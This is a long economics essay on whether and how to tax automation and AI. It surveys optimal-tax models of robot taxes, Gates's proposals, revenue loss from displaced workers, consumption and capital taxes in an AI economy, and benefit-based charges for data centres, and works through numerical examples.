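Acemoglu and colleagues then work out which rates would raise the same revenue with the least economic harm. The general rule is to tax more lightly whatever shrinks more when taxed. Based on studies of workers and savers, they assume that people work 0.7% more when they keep 1% more of their pay, and that savers supply 0.65% more capital when they keep 1% more of its return. These responses are similar, so the rule implies similar rates. But in their model employers already hire too few people, because wages include a job premium of about 15%, so labour should get the lower rate. The best rates are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital.

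Moving from the rates of the 2010s to those rates would raise employment by 4.02%, which is their estimate of the jobs lost to the tax code. Firms would automate 4.1% fewer tasks, and the labour share would rise by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more have less free time.

When the government has set its other taxes as well as it can, Acemoglu and colleagues find no reason to tax automation separately, which agrees with Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem. The argument for an automation tax applies when those other taxes fall short of that. If lawmakers leave existing rates alone, the best automation tax is 10.15%, so firms automate only where a machine cuts the cost of a task by more than that. Employment rises by 1.14%. Output falls by only 0.10%, because the machines that the tax keeps out were barely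 cheaper than people. With this tax, a $45,000 AI service would no longer replace a $50,000 bookkeeper, but a $15,000 service still would.

The automation tax applies only to tasks in which people still compete well with machines. More equipment in work that machines already do well makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so a tax on all machines would partly hurt the workers it was meant to protect. If lawmakers could also change the tax on capital, but not the tax on labour, they should cut the capital tax slightly, to 8.39%, and raise the automation tax to 12.9%.

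Acemoglu and colleagues also compare the capital tax cuts that Congress made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with three other ways of giving up the same revenue.

| Reform | Rise in employment | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cuts, as enacted | 1.01% | $162,851 |
| Capital tax cuts with an automation tax | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| Cut in labour taxes | 3.56% | $45,954 |
| Lower labour taxes and higher capital taxes | 5.06% | $32,378 |

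The last row is the reform they prefer. To raise the tax on capital, they suggest higher corporate income taxes and slower deductions.

### How firm the estimates are

These results depend heavily on how savers respond to tax. The paper uses an elasticity of 0.65, but the economist Eric Zwick, commenting on it, pointed to estimates between 6 and 14. Robert Hall thought that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, which is what the United States charged in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that a single firm can attract capital easily but the savings of a whole economy respond much less. When the paper assumes that capital markets work as badly as labour markets, the gains fall by about half.

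Zwick also doubted that quick deductions could drive much automation. These deductions change when a firm pays tax, not how much it deducts in total, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties that gained a lot from them with counties that gained less, and found that employment was 2% higher in the first group and wages were no different. Another study found that firms buying more equipment hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. So tax breaks for equipment can create jobs overall while reducing those for unskilled workers.

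Lawrence Katz, the other discussant, worried about foreign competition. In France, automation raised employment in industries that compete internationally but not in others, so a country that discouraged automation might lose the jobs it hoped to keep. He also doubted that a tax authority could tell which purchases replace people, and preferred wage subsidies for the workers most at risk.

Opponents of higher taxes on machines reject this diagnosis. ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates in a related MIT report and argued that taxing equipment more would hold wages back. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument about self-checkout machines overlooks what cashiers can do once freed for other work. That is fair about cashiers, but people in the model do move to other tasks. Employment falls because lower wages lead some people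 to work less or stop working.

### Equal treatment can mean lower taxes on work

In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argue that the tax system encourages firms to automate even where it would not otherwise be efficient, because most tax revenue comes from labour income and a firm can avoid tax by getting rid of employees. They want the system to be at least neutral between a human worker and a machine. Their options include refusing firms a deduction for machines that replace workers, charging them under a scheme modelled on unemployment insurance, and giving offsetting tax breaks for employing people.

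The standard reply is that a government can make the tax code neutral by lowering the tax on work. A payroll tax on machines would also not closely match the tax on a worker. The $15,000 that a firm pays for an AI service goes to engineers' salaries, electricity bills and shareholders' profits, and the state taxes much of that when it reaches people. Taxing the service as though it were an employee would tax some of this income twice.

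However, the labour tax cut in the table, from 25.5% to about 21%, gives up roughly a tenth of the revenue the government collected in 2000. Acemoglu and colleagues' preferred reform pays for most of this kind of change by taxing capital more, so neutrality in their sense requires both lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital.

The economist Raghuram Rajan applies the same argument to AI in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. He writes that governments should first find and remove the ways their tax systems favour machines. American firms, he notes, pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. Because governments are short of money, he also suggests a token tax that starts low and rises with experience, possibly with a credit for firms that train their staff and keep them in work.

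A firm that replaces a bookkeeper on $50,000 a year with AI costing $15,000 saves $3,825 in payroll tax. A tax of about a quarter on the AI bill would offset that payroll tax saving, but the firm would still be $35,000 a year better off. Levelling the tax treatment matters most where people and machines cost nearly the same.

### What an income tax cannot do

In the second argument, the government wants clerks to have more money but cannot set a separate tax rate for each kind of work, as Diamond and Mirrlees assumed it could. Better-paid people can then claim help meant for clerks.

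Suppose clerks earn $20 an hour and engineers earn $50. A clerk who works 2,000 hours a year earns $40,000, and the state pays a benefit to people with that income. An engineer can earn $40,000 in 800 hours, collect the same benefit and take the rest of the year off. The more generous the benefit, the more engineers will do this, which limits how much the state can give.

Now suppose a tax on robots raises clerks' pay to $22 an hour, because robots compete with clerks, and cuts engineers' pay to $48, because robots make engineers more productive. A clerk then earns $44,000, and an engineer has to work 917 hours to earn the same. Engineers now have less reason to cut their hours to collect the payment, so the state can be more generous to clerks.

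*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) puts this reasoning into a model with two groups: routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots help. In its simplest version, robots and routine workers do the same tasks equally well, so a routine worker can earn only what a robot costs, including the tax. The formulas give the following effects if working hours stay the same and non-routine workers receive 48% of income, the value the paper uses for the United States.

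| Robot tax | Routine wage | Non-routine wage | Output lost, as a share of what non-routine workers produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5% | −5.1% | 0.26% |
| 10% | +10% | −9.8% | 0.93% |
| 20% | +20% | −17.9% | 3.1% |

A small tax wastes very little, because the robots it keeps out were only just worth buying. The waste grows much faster than the tax rate, so the best tax is usually small. In the model, some tax is worthwhile whenever people still do some routine work and the government wants to move more income to routine workers than engineers' behaviour allows.

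All the gains and losses here come through wages, and output is highest with no tax, so the tax does not correct an inefficiency. The government gives up some output because it cares who gets the rest. If it could tax engineers and clerks separately, it would leave robots untaxed, in line with the theorem.

The argument also requires the two groups to do different kinds of work. If engineers were just faster clerks, a robot tax would change both wages by the same proportion, so it would not make it harder for an engineer to match a clerk's income. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that in this case the government should not distort production, even when everyone faces the same income tax.

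### A tax that ends when the affected workers retire

In Rebelo and colleagues' full model, people choose routine or non-routine work before they start their careers and cannot change later, so only new generations can respond to falling robot prices by training for non-routine work. The best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. A VoxEU column by the same economists gives 7%, 3% and 1%, then zero.

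The tax ends because helping routine workers affects each generation differently. Older workers have already chosen their occupations, so a more generous policy does not change what they trained for. Younger people are still choosing, and generous support for routine workers would lead more of them into jobs that robots are taking. The best policy for them keeps the rewards for non-routine work high. Under that policy, 88% of the first new generation choose non-routine work, compared with 71% under existing taxes.

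Rebelo and colleagues estimate that the United States already taxes robots at 1.8% of their price through ordinary taxes on capital income. Their policy would therefore raise the tax noticeably in the first decade but set it below the current level by the third.

The robot tax makes society as a whole better off by 0.21% of consumption, nearly the same as the 0.20% that Beraja and Zorzi found for a tax based on borrowing limits. The changes are much larger for some groups. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2% of consumption, and older non-routine workers lose about as much.

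Faster progress shortens the period in which a tax is worthwhile. If robot prices fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax rate is 5.7% in the first decade and 0.2% in the second. By then, routine workers work so few hours that raising their hourly wage helps them little, while keeping out very cheap robots is costly. For AI that improves quickly, this model supports a tax for about ten years.

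A government would find it hard to keep to the plan. By the 2040s another group of routine workers will be too old to retrain, and taxing robots to help them will look as attractive as it did the first time. But if young people expect the tax to continue, fewer of them will train for other work, so the policy is best only if the government can commit to ending the tax.

The best size for the robot tax also depends on how good the income tax is. The 2019 version of the paper tests a government that can use only a simple income tax with no minimum payment to everybody. In that case, the best robot tax can reach 30%. That combination still does badly on output and equality, and adding a minimum payment improves both.

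### Setting the rate from what happens to wages

Rebelo and colleagues have to specify how robots and people combine to produce goods. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid this by basing their formula on how much a new technology changes pay at each level of the wage distribution, which economists can measure. Like Rebelo and colleagues, they assume that people with the same income face the same tax whatever their job, so the reason for the tax is the same.

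To find the rate, they imagine raising the robot tax slightly and adjusting the income tax so that people at every level of income end up as well off as before. Where the robot tax has narrowed wage gaps, the income tax can redistribute less and so discourage work less. The robot tax is at its best rate when the production lost by raising it further would equal the gain from discouraging work less. Because the comparison leaves the distribution of well-being unchanged, the formula gives a rate without requiring a judgement about how much to value equality.

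The 2022 manuscript uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on robots and American wages to estimate a robot tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, an article about the journal version, gives 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Either tax would be far too low to save most of the jobs that machines can do cheaply.

For Chinese imports, the manuscript gives a tariff of only 0.02% to 0.12%, although their estimated effect on wages is similar to that of robots. Americans spend far more on these imports than on robots, so a tariff has to distort much more spending to achieve the same change in wages. This partly supports Summers's comparison between machines and trade, since the same principle covers both but leads to different rates.

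Costinot and Werning also show, in a simple example, that the best tax on machines can fall as they get cheaper, even while inequality rises and the government cares most about the poorest. This matches what Rebelo and colleagues find, and it means the case for a robot tax need not grow with the number of robots.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) shows that the best policy may even be a subsidy. Its model has three groups of workers instead of two: manual workers such as carers, routine workers such as clerks, and professionals such as engineers. Suppose carers earn $15 an hour, clerks $20 and engineers $50. A robot tax that raises clerks' pay to $22 narrows the gap between clerks and engineers but widens the gap between clerks and carers. A government that cares more about the second gap should subsidise robots. This balance can shift with robot prices, because cheaper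 robots push clerks' pay down towards that of carers or below it. For the United States, Thuemmel finds that the optimal tax is positive but the gains from it are small, and both become negligible as robots get cheaper.

### AI that lowers professional pay

In these models, the machines help professionals and mostly lower the pay of people who earn less. AI may instead compete with professionals. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with cognitive and manual workers, in which ordinary equipment raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay and AI lowers it. As in the other models, the government cannot see which kind of worker someone is.

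Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 and a plumber $40,000. The government wants to help plumbers, but it can only give so much before bookkeepers work less to claim the same help. AI narrows the gap by pushing down bookkeepers' pay, so the best policy subsidises AI and taxes ordinary equipment. Now suppose better AI pushes the bookkeeper's pay down to $30,000. The government should then help bookkeepers, but too much help would lead plumbers to work less to claim it. AI now widens the gap, so the government should tax AI and subsidise ordinary equipment and manual work. A universal basic income does not change either result.

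Growiec and colleagues say the turning point comes when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In their model, however, nobody can switch between the two kinds of work, and the tax becomes optimal when manual workers would gain from claiming the treatment meant for cognitive workers. The two descriptions are consistent if both follow from manual work becoming better paid.

They do not calculate a tax rate or say when an economy would reach the turning point. They cite evidence that AI has so far narrowed wage gaps between workers. If cognitive workers are still better paid, their model implies that governments should be subsidising AI.

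## The public goods case from revenue: automation and the taxes that pay for services

A tax code that taxes workers more heavily than machines encourages firms to replace people, and the government may lose revenue each time they do. Bill Gates has made this argument since 2017, linking a tax on automation to the schools, hospitals and pensions that wage taxes help to fund.

### Gates's argument in 2017 and 2026

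Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*, gives the full interview in which Gates proposed taxing a robot that takes over $50,000 of work. Gates wanted displaced workers to move into looking after old people, teaching smaller classes or helping children with special needs, where he saw an "immense shortage" of staff. Many of the people who need such help have low incomes, so he thought governments would have to pay for it. Governments raise part of that money by taxing wages, and Gates said "you can't just give up that income tax". He also accepted that the tax might slow automation, which would give the worst-hit communities time to adjust.

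Gates's August 2026 essay, as reported by Pringle, is more pessimistic about where displaced workers will go. He expects governments to collect less income tax because fewer people will be working, just as more of them need retraining and benefits. Some economists call a tax on robots and AI tokens wasteful, but Gates replies that AI will make the world rich enough to afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Etzioni also supports the tax.

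### Where the money comes from

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), the federal government collected $4.49 trillion in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

| Source | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 52.8% |
| Payroll taxes and other social insurance | 33.9% |
| Corporate income tax | 6.5% |
| Customs duties | 3.4% |
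| Everything else | 3.3% |

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about a fifth of individual income tax revenue to investments and business profits. They count the rest, which comes from wages and retirement income, as tax on labour. On this basis, taxes on labour made up about three quarters of federal revenue in 2023, and the same calculation for 2026 gives 76%.

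European countries rely more than the United States on taxing what people buy. Every member of the European Union charges value-added tax (VAT) at a standard rate of at least 15%. Firms add VAT to their prices but reclaim the VAT they paid on their own purchases, so the tax falls on the final buyer. The US federal government has no general tax of this kind, although most states tax sales.

Different levels of government pay for the services on Gates's list. Social Security, Medicare and other health programmes took half of federal spending over the ten months, while the Department of Education took less than 1%. American schools and fire departments depend mainly on states and towns, which raise much of their money from property and sales taxes. Of these services, pensions and hospital care for the elderly are the most exposed to a fall in wages, because payroll taxes go into trust funds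 set aside for them.

Federal revenue shows no sign of that fall yet. Income tax withheld at source, mostly from pay, was 6% higher than in the same months a year earlier. American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) reports a 3% rise in payroll tax, which it attributes to higher wages and salaries, and a 24% drop in corporate income tax, which it attributes to the larger deductions for some investments in the 2025 tax law. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) shows the corporate share of revenue falling from 8.6% in the 2025 fiscal year to 6.8% in the twelve months to June 2026. These totals cannot show how much tax the country would have collected without AI. But the tax that has shrunk so far is the one Congress cut, the tax on profits, where the gains from automation should appear.

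### The budget after one bookkeeper leaves

Suppose the bookkeeper earning $50,000 is single, has no children and takes the standard deduction, which is $16,100 in 2026. She pays $3,820 in federal income tax. She and her employer together pay $7,650 in payroll tax, so the treasury collects $11,470 a year from her job.

When the firm switches to the $15,000 AI service, it saves the bookkeeper's salary and its half of the payroll tax. Its profit rises by $38,825, and a 21% tax on that brings in $8,153. If the AI company makes a $3,000 profit on the service, it pays another $630. The AI company's engineers pay tax too, but they would probably pay it in another job anyway. Suppose also that unemployment benefit replaces half of the bookkeeper's pay for 26 weeks.

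| | New job at $30,000 | No job, first year | No job, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on the old wage | −$11,470 | −$11,470 | −$11,470 |
| Tax on the new wage | +$6,010 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax on the firm's extra profit | +$8,153 | +$8,153 | +$8,153 |
| Tax on the AI company's profit | +$630 | +$630 | +$630 |
| Unemployment benefit | $0 | −$12,500 | $0 |
| Balance for the public budget | +$3,323 | −$15,187 | −$2,687 |

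If she moves straight into the new job, the public budget gains. If she spends six months on benefit first, the budget is $11,752 down in the first year and needs about three and a half more years to recover. If she never works again, the loss is permanent, though small after the first year. It could become a gain if the firm paid the rest of its extra profit to shareholders who owed 15% tax on dividends, because the treasury would collect another $4,601 a year. In practice, pension funds and foreign investors hold many of the shares and pay much less tax.

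The result depends at least as much on the firm's tax bill as on the bookkeeper's next job. If the firm has enough deductions to wipe out the tax on its extra profit, or books the profit abroad, the $3,323 gain becomes a $4,830 loss even though she is working. The same loss occurs if competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to households through lower prices, because no federal tax applies to the households' benefit.

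Moving income from pay to profit reduces tax revenue even when nobody loses a job. In the city of 100 bookkeepers, the 60 who stayed saw their pay fall from $50,000 to $30,000, and their employers gained what they lost. Each pay cut costs the treasury $5,460 in tax on wages and brings in $4,521 in tax on profits, a net loss of $939, because the treasury takes 27% of the lost pay but only 21% of the added profit. Automation in the city as a whole still adds about $77,000 a year to the budget, if all 40 displaced bookkeepers find work immediately and every firm pays its tax.

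A bookkeeper who pays less payroll tax earns a smaller pension, so lower pension payments later offset part of the lost revenue. But tax on the firm's profit goes into the general budget and does not directly support the Social Security trust fund.

In 2017, Gates proposed taxing the machine "at a similar level" to the worker it replaces. The state would then have to collect $11,470 on a $15,000 automated service, a rate of 76%, and the firm would still save money by switching to it.

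### Whether the lost revenue is an externality

The bookkeeper and her employer do not take the treasury's loss into account, so the loss looks like a fiscal externality. *Taxation of Automation and Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Labour Policy* (Ooi and Goh, 2019) makes this argument about public spending. Workers displaced by machines need support and retraining. They or society pay for this, and the firm that chose to automate pays none of the cost. Ooi and Goh therefore want a Pigouvian tax to slow automation and pay for the retraining.

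Ooi and Goh would intervene only where unemployment is widespread, irreversible and clearly due to automation. Bank tellers who lost work to cash machines could move into other customer service, but truck drivers replaced by self-driving trucks might have no skill that another employer wants. Ooi and Goh would change how quickly firms can deduct the cost of equipment, so that machines that replace workers get less favourable tax treatment than machines that help them.

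Their definition combines two kinds of cost. The worker's loss comes through her wage, so it is a price effect unless something prevents her from bargaining, borrowing or insuring herself. The $12,500 in benefit is different because taxpayers have no part in the bargain and no one on the firm's side makes a matching gain. American states already charge employers for some of this cost by raising the unemployment insurance tax rate of firms whose former staff claim benefits.

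A corrective tax based on the public budget would also have awkward results. If the bookkeeper goes straight to a new job, the budget gains $3,323, so by the same logic the firm should get a subsidy. If she finds no work, a one-off charge of $15,187 would cover the first year's cost, but a firm that saves $38,825 every year would pay it and automate anyway. Retiring at 60, moving to part-time hours or leaving to become a badly paid musician would also reduce tax revenue, and nobody suggests charging her for those choices.

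The more common reply is that the gap comes from what the state chooses to tax. Suppose its only tax were 10% on everything households buy. The bookkeeper who moves to a $30,000 job spends $20,000 less, and the firm's owners or customers have $35,000 more to spend. Once they spend it, the state collects $1,500 more than before. It doesn't need to tax the machine, because it taxes the income when it is spent, whoever receives it.

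Changing the tax base closes only part of the revenue gap, though. If the bookkeeper never works again, households have $15,000 less to spend in total, and the state loses $1,500 and still has to pay her benefit. With a tax on spending, revenue rises when replacing a worker adds to output and falls when it doesn't. The argument from lost revenue therefore depends on whether displaced workers find useful work, as the price-effect argument did.

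### When wages can no longer carry the budget

Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, describes the longer-term problem as a dilemma: "as the need for taxation rises, the ease of taxation declines". When people lose their jobs, they need public money and no longer pay the taxes on wages that helped supply it. Korinek recommends taxing whoever gains from the technology, starting with the owners of assets in fixed supply, such as land in Silicon Valley.

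Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, turn this into a formal model. They ask how much a government could raise from wages alone as AI takes over more of the work. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when they keep less of their pay, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + ε·s)

Revenue from taxing labour cannot exceed what workers earn, and a higher rate leads people to work less, which shrinks the tax base. The table uses an ε of 0.7 for this response, close to the value that Acemoglu and colleagues assumed.

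| Labour share | Tax rate on wages that raises most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 40% | 78% | 31% |
| 30% | 83% | 25% |
| 20% | 88% | 18% |
| 5% | 97% | 5% |

American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of national output in tax. If labour's share of output fell to around 30%, no tax on wages, however high, could raise that much. As the share approached zero, so would the revenue from taxing wages.

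The formula gives revenue relative to output, and AI may raise output a great deal. If output tripled while the labour share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would stay the same and could yield the same tax in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this, but expect a government that cares about inequality to look for other revenue because workers would have fallen far behind everyone else.

### Why consumption taxes come next

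They propose replacing the wage tax with a tax on consumption. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. That sales tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Unlike a wage tax alone, it reaches people who live on their investments, and it keeps raising revenue when wages disappear.

A tax on income from capital would reach the same people, but it would discourage saving and so leave fewer machines to produce goods later. Money invested at 5% for thirty years grows to 4.3 times the original sum. If the state takes 30% of the return each year, it grows to only 2.8 times, so the saver can buy 35% less at the end. A sales tax at a constant rate takes the same share of spending whenever people spend, so it gives nobody a reason to spend sooner. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government can replace any constant tax on ordinary capital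 income with a higher consumption tax and leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes. Neither is true of the displaced workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model, who are short of cash just when a higher sales tax would hit them. A new consumption tax also falls on the savings of retirees who already paid income tax on the wages they saved. This one-time charge on existing wealth accounts for much of the tax's efficiency, and people who have just retired could reasonably call it unfair. Moving from a wage tax to a sales tax also leaves the incentive to stop working unchanged, since people work to buy things.

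In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the ideal policy for an economy with no paid work is an extremely high consumption tax that funds an equal income for everyone. They treat this as a direction for policy rather than a plan, because high rates encourage evasion and lead people to make at home what they would otherwise buy. They calculate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of 37.5%. The highest standard VAT rate in the European Union is Hungary's 27%. If consumption taxes cannot go high enough, they see a supporting role for taxes on capital income.

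They would tax economic rents heavily from the start. An economic rent is a return above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as the income from unimproved land, radio spectrum or a monopoly. Taxing rents does not discourage anything useful. But they are hard to distinguish from ordinary rewards for risk, since a company that makes a fortune from AI may have been one of twenty that tried.

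### Taxing AI at the till

Korinek and Lockwood support taxes on tokens, robot services and digital services, but only when the buyer is a household. A business that uses AI to make something else would pay no tax on the AI, and the state would instead tax the finished product when the business sold it. The exemption for businesses follows from Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem.

Under these rules, the AI service that replaced the bookkeeper goes untaxed because a firm bought it. Korinek and Lockwood's token tax therefore exempts the purchases that Gates's token tax is meant to discourage. Their tax would also raise little. If 100 million people each paid $240 a year for an AI assistant, a 10% tax would bring in $2.4 billion, compared with the nearly $4.5 trillion the federal government collected in ten months. Most of the revenue in their plan has to come from taxing everything else that people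 buy.

Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, and state that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. AI companies would benefit from Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax computing or business use of AI, but that advice rests on a theorem from 1971, and Albrecht reached a similar conclusion about compute taxes. Korinek and Lockwood also propose taxing monopoly profits at high rates, and eventually taxing AI capital itself, which AI companies would have less reason to welcome.

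### Why machines come last

Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which most of the capital belongs to AI systems, or to a few people who already have everything they want. The systems put nearly all their output into building more data centres and power plants. Wages are negligible and households buy little, so taxes on wages and consumption raise little revenue and the government has to tax capital directly.

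Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the capital is worth $100 billion and would grow by 20% a year without tax. If the government takes 4% of the total after each year's growth, it collects $4.8 billion in the first year, and the capital still grows by about 15% a year. If it takes 20%, it collects $24 billion in the first year, but the capital shrinks by 4% a year. By the tenth year, the lower rate brings in more annual revenue.

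In the basic version of the model, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later, which economists often put at around 4% a year. How fast the capital grows doesn't matter, because faster growth has two effects that cancel out. It makes the future richer, which is a reason to take more now, but it also means each dollar left to grow will earn more, which is a reason to take less. With a different but realistic assumption about people's preferences, growth does matter, and the best rate in the paper's example is about 11%.

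This stage is hypothetical, and Korinek and Lockwood present it as a way to test tax systems. They prefer that governments buy shares in AI companies through a public investment fund in the period before it. Such a fund would earn little if AI disappointed and a great deal if AI replaced most workers, so the fund would pay out most when revenue from wages was falling.

### The dispute over taxing capital now

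In the kind of model that Korinek and Lockwood use, if capital receives 40% of income, having 10% fewer machines lowers wages by about 4%. According to TaxProf Blog, Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to break this link between machines and wages soon, so they would not wait to tax capital.

The link no longer holds if machines do everything that workers do. A bookkeeper competing with a perfect substitute that costs $15,000 cannot earn more than $15,000. A 20% tax on the substitute would raise the most she could earn to $18,000, so taxing capital would help her.

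Albrecht replies that the link holds until robots have completely taken over, but this claims too much, because new machines could hurt some groups of workers long before they hurt all of them. But even if Trammell and Patel are right about wages, their conclusion doesn't follow. Korinek and Lockwood's reason for not taxing capital income would still apply in an economy with no wages, because people who live on public payments also depend on future output. A tax that discourages investment reduces that output. To show that capital taxes should come first, Trammell and Patel would need a different premise, such as that consumption taxes cannot raise enough or that the owners of AI will never spend most of what they gain.

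According to the TaxProf Blog summary, a consumption tax can replace a wage tax only if AI creates so much value that people buy more than ever while working less than ever. That condition seems reasonable for the medium term but may not last.

### Services that still need people

AI will also affect how much revenue governments need, because it will change what public services cost. Teaching and nursing take about as many hours as they used to, while factories need less and less labour for each product. When productivity raises pay elsewhere, schools have to pay more to keep their teachers, so lessons become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

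The rising cost of public services does not necessarily require higher tax rates. Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 90 make chairs and 10 teach. Each chairmaker produces 10 chairs a day, chairs sell for $20, and everybody earns $200 a day. If new tools let each chairmaker produce 20 chairs a day at the same price, everyone's pay rises to $400, including the teachers'. The cost of a school day rises from $2,000 (100 chairs) to $4,000 (200 chairs), but a 10% tax on wages still covers it because total wages have also doubled.

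The rate rises when machines replace workers instead of making them more productive. In the last two columns, robots replace half of the richer town's chairmakers. The example leaves out the robots' running costs.

| | Richer town | Displaced workers stay jobless | Displaced workers take public care jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages per day | $40,000 | $22,000 | $40,000 |
| Income of robot owners | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
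| Pay of public employees | $4,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Tax rate if only wages are taxed | 10% | 18% | 55% |
| Tax rate if all income is taxed | 10% | 10% | 38% |

The right-hand column shows Gates's 2017 plan carried out in full, with all the workers whom robots replace moving into public care work. The plan is feasible because the town has as many chairs as before and 45 more carers, but taxes on wages alone could not fund it. This supports Gates's claim that the money must come partly from the gains of automation. It does not show that the tax should fall on robots, because a tax on the owners' income or on everybody's spending would also reach those gains.

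Automating the services would reduce their cost. If AI let each teacher teach twice as many pupils equally well, the richer town could run its school for $2,000 a day, with a 5% tax. Gates expects AI to make medicine and education cheaper and wants his tax to exempt such uses. Without the exemption, a token tax would raise the costs of the hospitals and schools it was supposed to fund. But Gates, in *Guest essay*, also proposes a "Human Reserved" category of jobs and suggests that in education and mental health care a person should stay in charge and use the technology as a tool. The more of this work the state reserves for people, the more closely its costs will follow wages, and the more it will need a tax that does not depend on wages.

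## The public goods case from benefit: should firms that automate pay for what they use?

The need for revenue does not explain why firms that automate should pay more than other firms, since a tax on all income or all spending would also fund teachers and carers. Some supporters of a tax add that these firms use what taxes pay for and owe a share of the cost. They rely on the benefit principle, the view that people and firms should pay tax in proportion to what they gain from public services. Elizabeth Warren, now a US senator, gave a well-known version when she told factory owners that they moved their goods "on the roads the rest of us paid for" and hired workers whom others had paid to educate. Voyiakis (2025), in *The moral force of the benefit principle*, notes that the idea appeals to both libertarians and progressives, although most tax theorists reject it as a general rule.

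### Lindahl's rule with a data centre in town

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl turned the principle into a method of setting prices that Ann, Ben and Cara could use for their streetlights. Suppose a town has ruled out letting any building burn and is deciding how many fire crews to fund at $1 million a year each.

| Crew | Worth to households | Worth to a staffed factory | Worth to a data centre | Together |
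|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $900,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2nd | $600,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| 3rd | $300,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |

The town should fund two crews, because the second is worth exactly its cost. For each crew, users pay what the second one is worth to them, which is $600,000 for households, $250,000 for the factory and $150,000 for the data centre. The data centre therefore pays $300,000 a year for protection it values at $450,000.

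If firms pay for the fire service according to benefit, automation changes what a firm owes only if it changes what the service is worth to that firm. A factory that replaced its staff with robots might owe less, because fewer lives would be at risk there, or more, because it would have more expensive equipment to lose.

The payments also depend on which benefit the town counts. If it split the bill by the total value of the two crews instead of the value of the last one, the data centre would pay about $346,000. Scherf and Weinzierl (2020), in *Understanding Different Approaches to Benefit-Based Taxation*, describe four main ways to base taxes on benefit, so agreeing on the principle does not determine how much each taxpayer owes.

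### What AI companies take from the public

Publicly funded research produced the early internet, and public schools and universities trained many of the engineers who build AI systems. Courts enforce AI companies' contracts, and the state created the legal form of the company. AI companies also depend on power grids and fire protection. Other large businesses benefit in similar ways.

AI companies differ from other firms that automate because of their training data. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 240 billion tokens of text and Meta's more recent Llama 3 from 15 trillion. In many cases the writers neither agreed to this nor received anything for it. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, argue that most of these works are ordinary people's posts on sites such as Reddit, GitHub and YouTube, rather than published books or songs.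 Tracing each contribution to its writer is hopeless, which they call a "missing authors problem", so they would compensate the public as a whole.

### A data centre's bill, service by service

Local governments have tried to compare what data centres pay with what they cost. *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), which the consultancy PFM wrote for Prince William County, Virginia, estimates a business's cost to the county from the number of people it employs. The county has 0.62 school pupils and 3.44 residents for every job. It spends $7,433 on each pupil and $1,562 per resident on everything else, so the method assigns about $10,000 a year to each job. The data centres had 650 permanent employees, so their estimated cost was $3.0 million for schools and $3.5 million for other services. They paid $87 million in tax, or $13.41 for each dollar of estimated cost.

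Data centres seem to need little from the county's fire and police services because, according to PFM, they generally have their own security and sophisticated fire suppression. They also have few staff and visitors to wear out the roads. But an average cost per job can miss a large expense, such as a new fire station needed to serve a cluster of data centres. PFM also left out noise, spoiled views and carbon emissions because it could not put a price on them.

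Power and water are different, because data centres use a lot of both. Faivre and Cen write that local taxpayers often pay for the resulting upgrades. Here the benefit principle leads to a direct charge for use, like Ohio's rule that data centres pay for most of the capacity they reserve. Such a charge depends on how much power a building needs, regardless of whether it does work that people used to do.

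The test gives its strangest answer for schools and hospitals, which machines don't use. Suppose a factory in the county cuts its staff from 500 to 20. By PFM's method, its cost to the county falls from about $5 million to $200,000, although the 480 people it dismissed still live there and their children still go to school. Because the method divides the county's pupils by its jobs, each lost job slightly raises the cost assigned to every remaining employer. A county that taxed firms this way would reward the factory for automating and shift its costs onto firms that still employ people.

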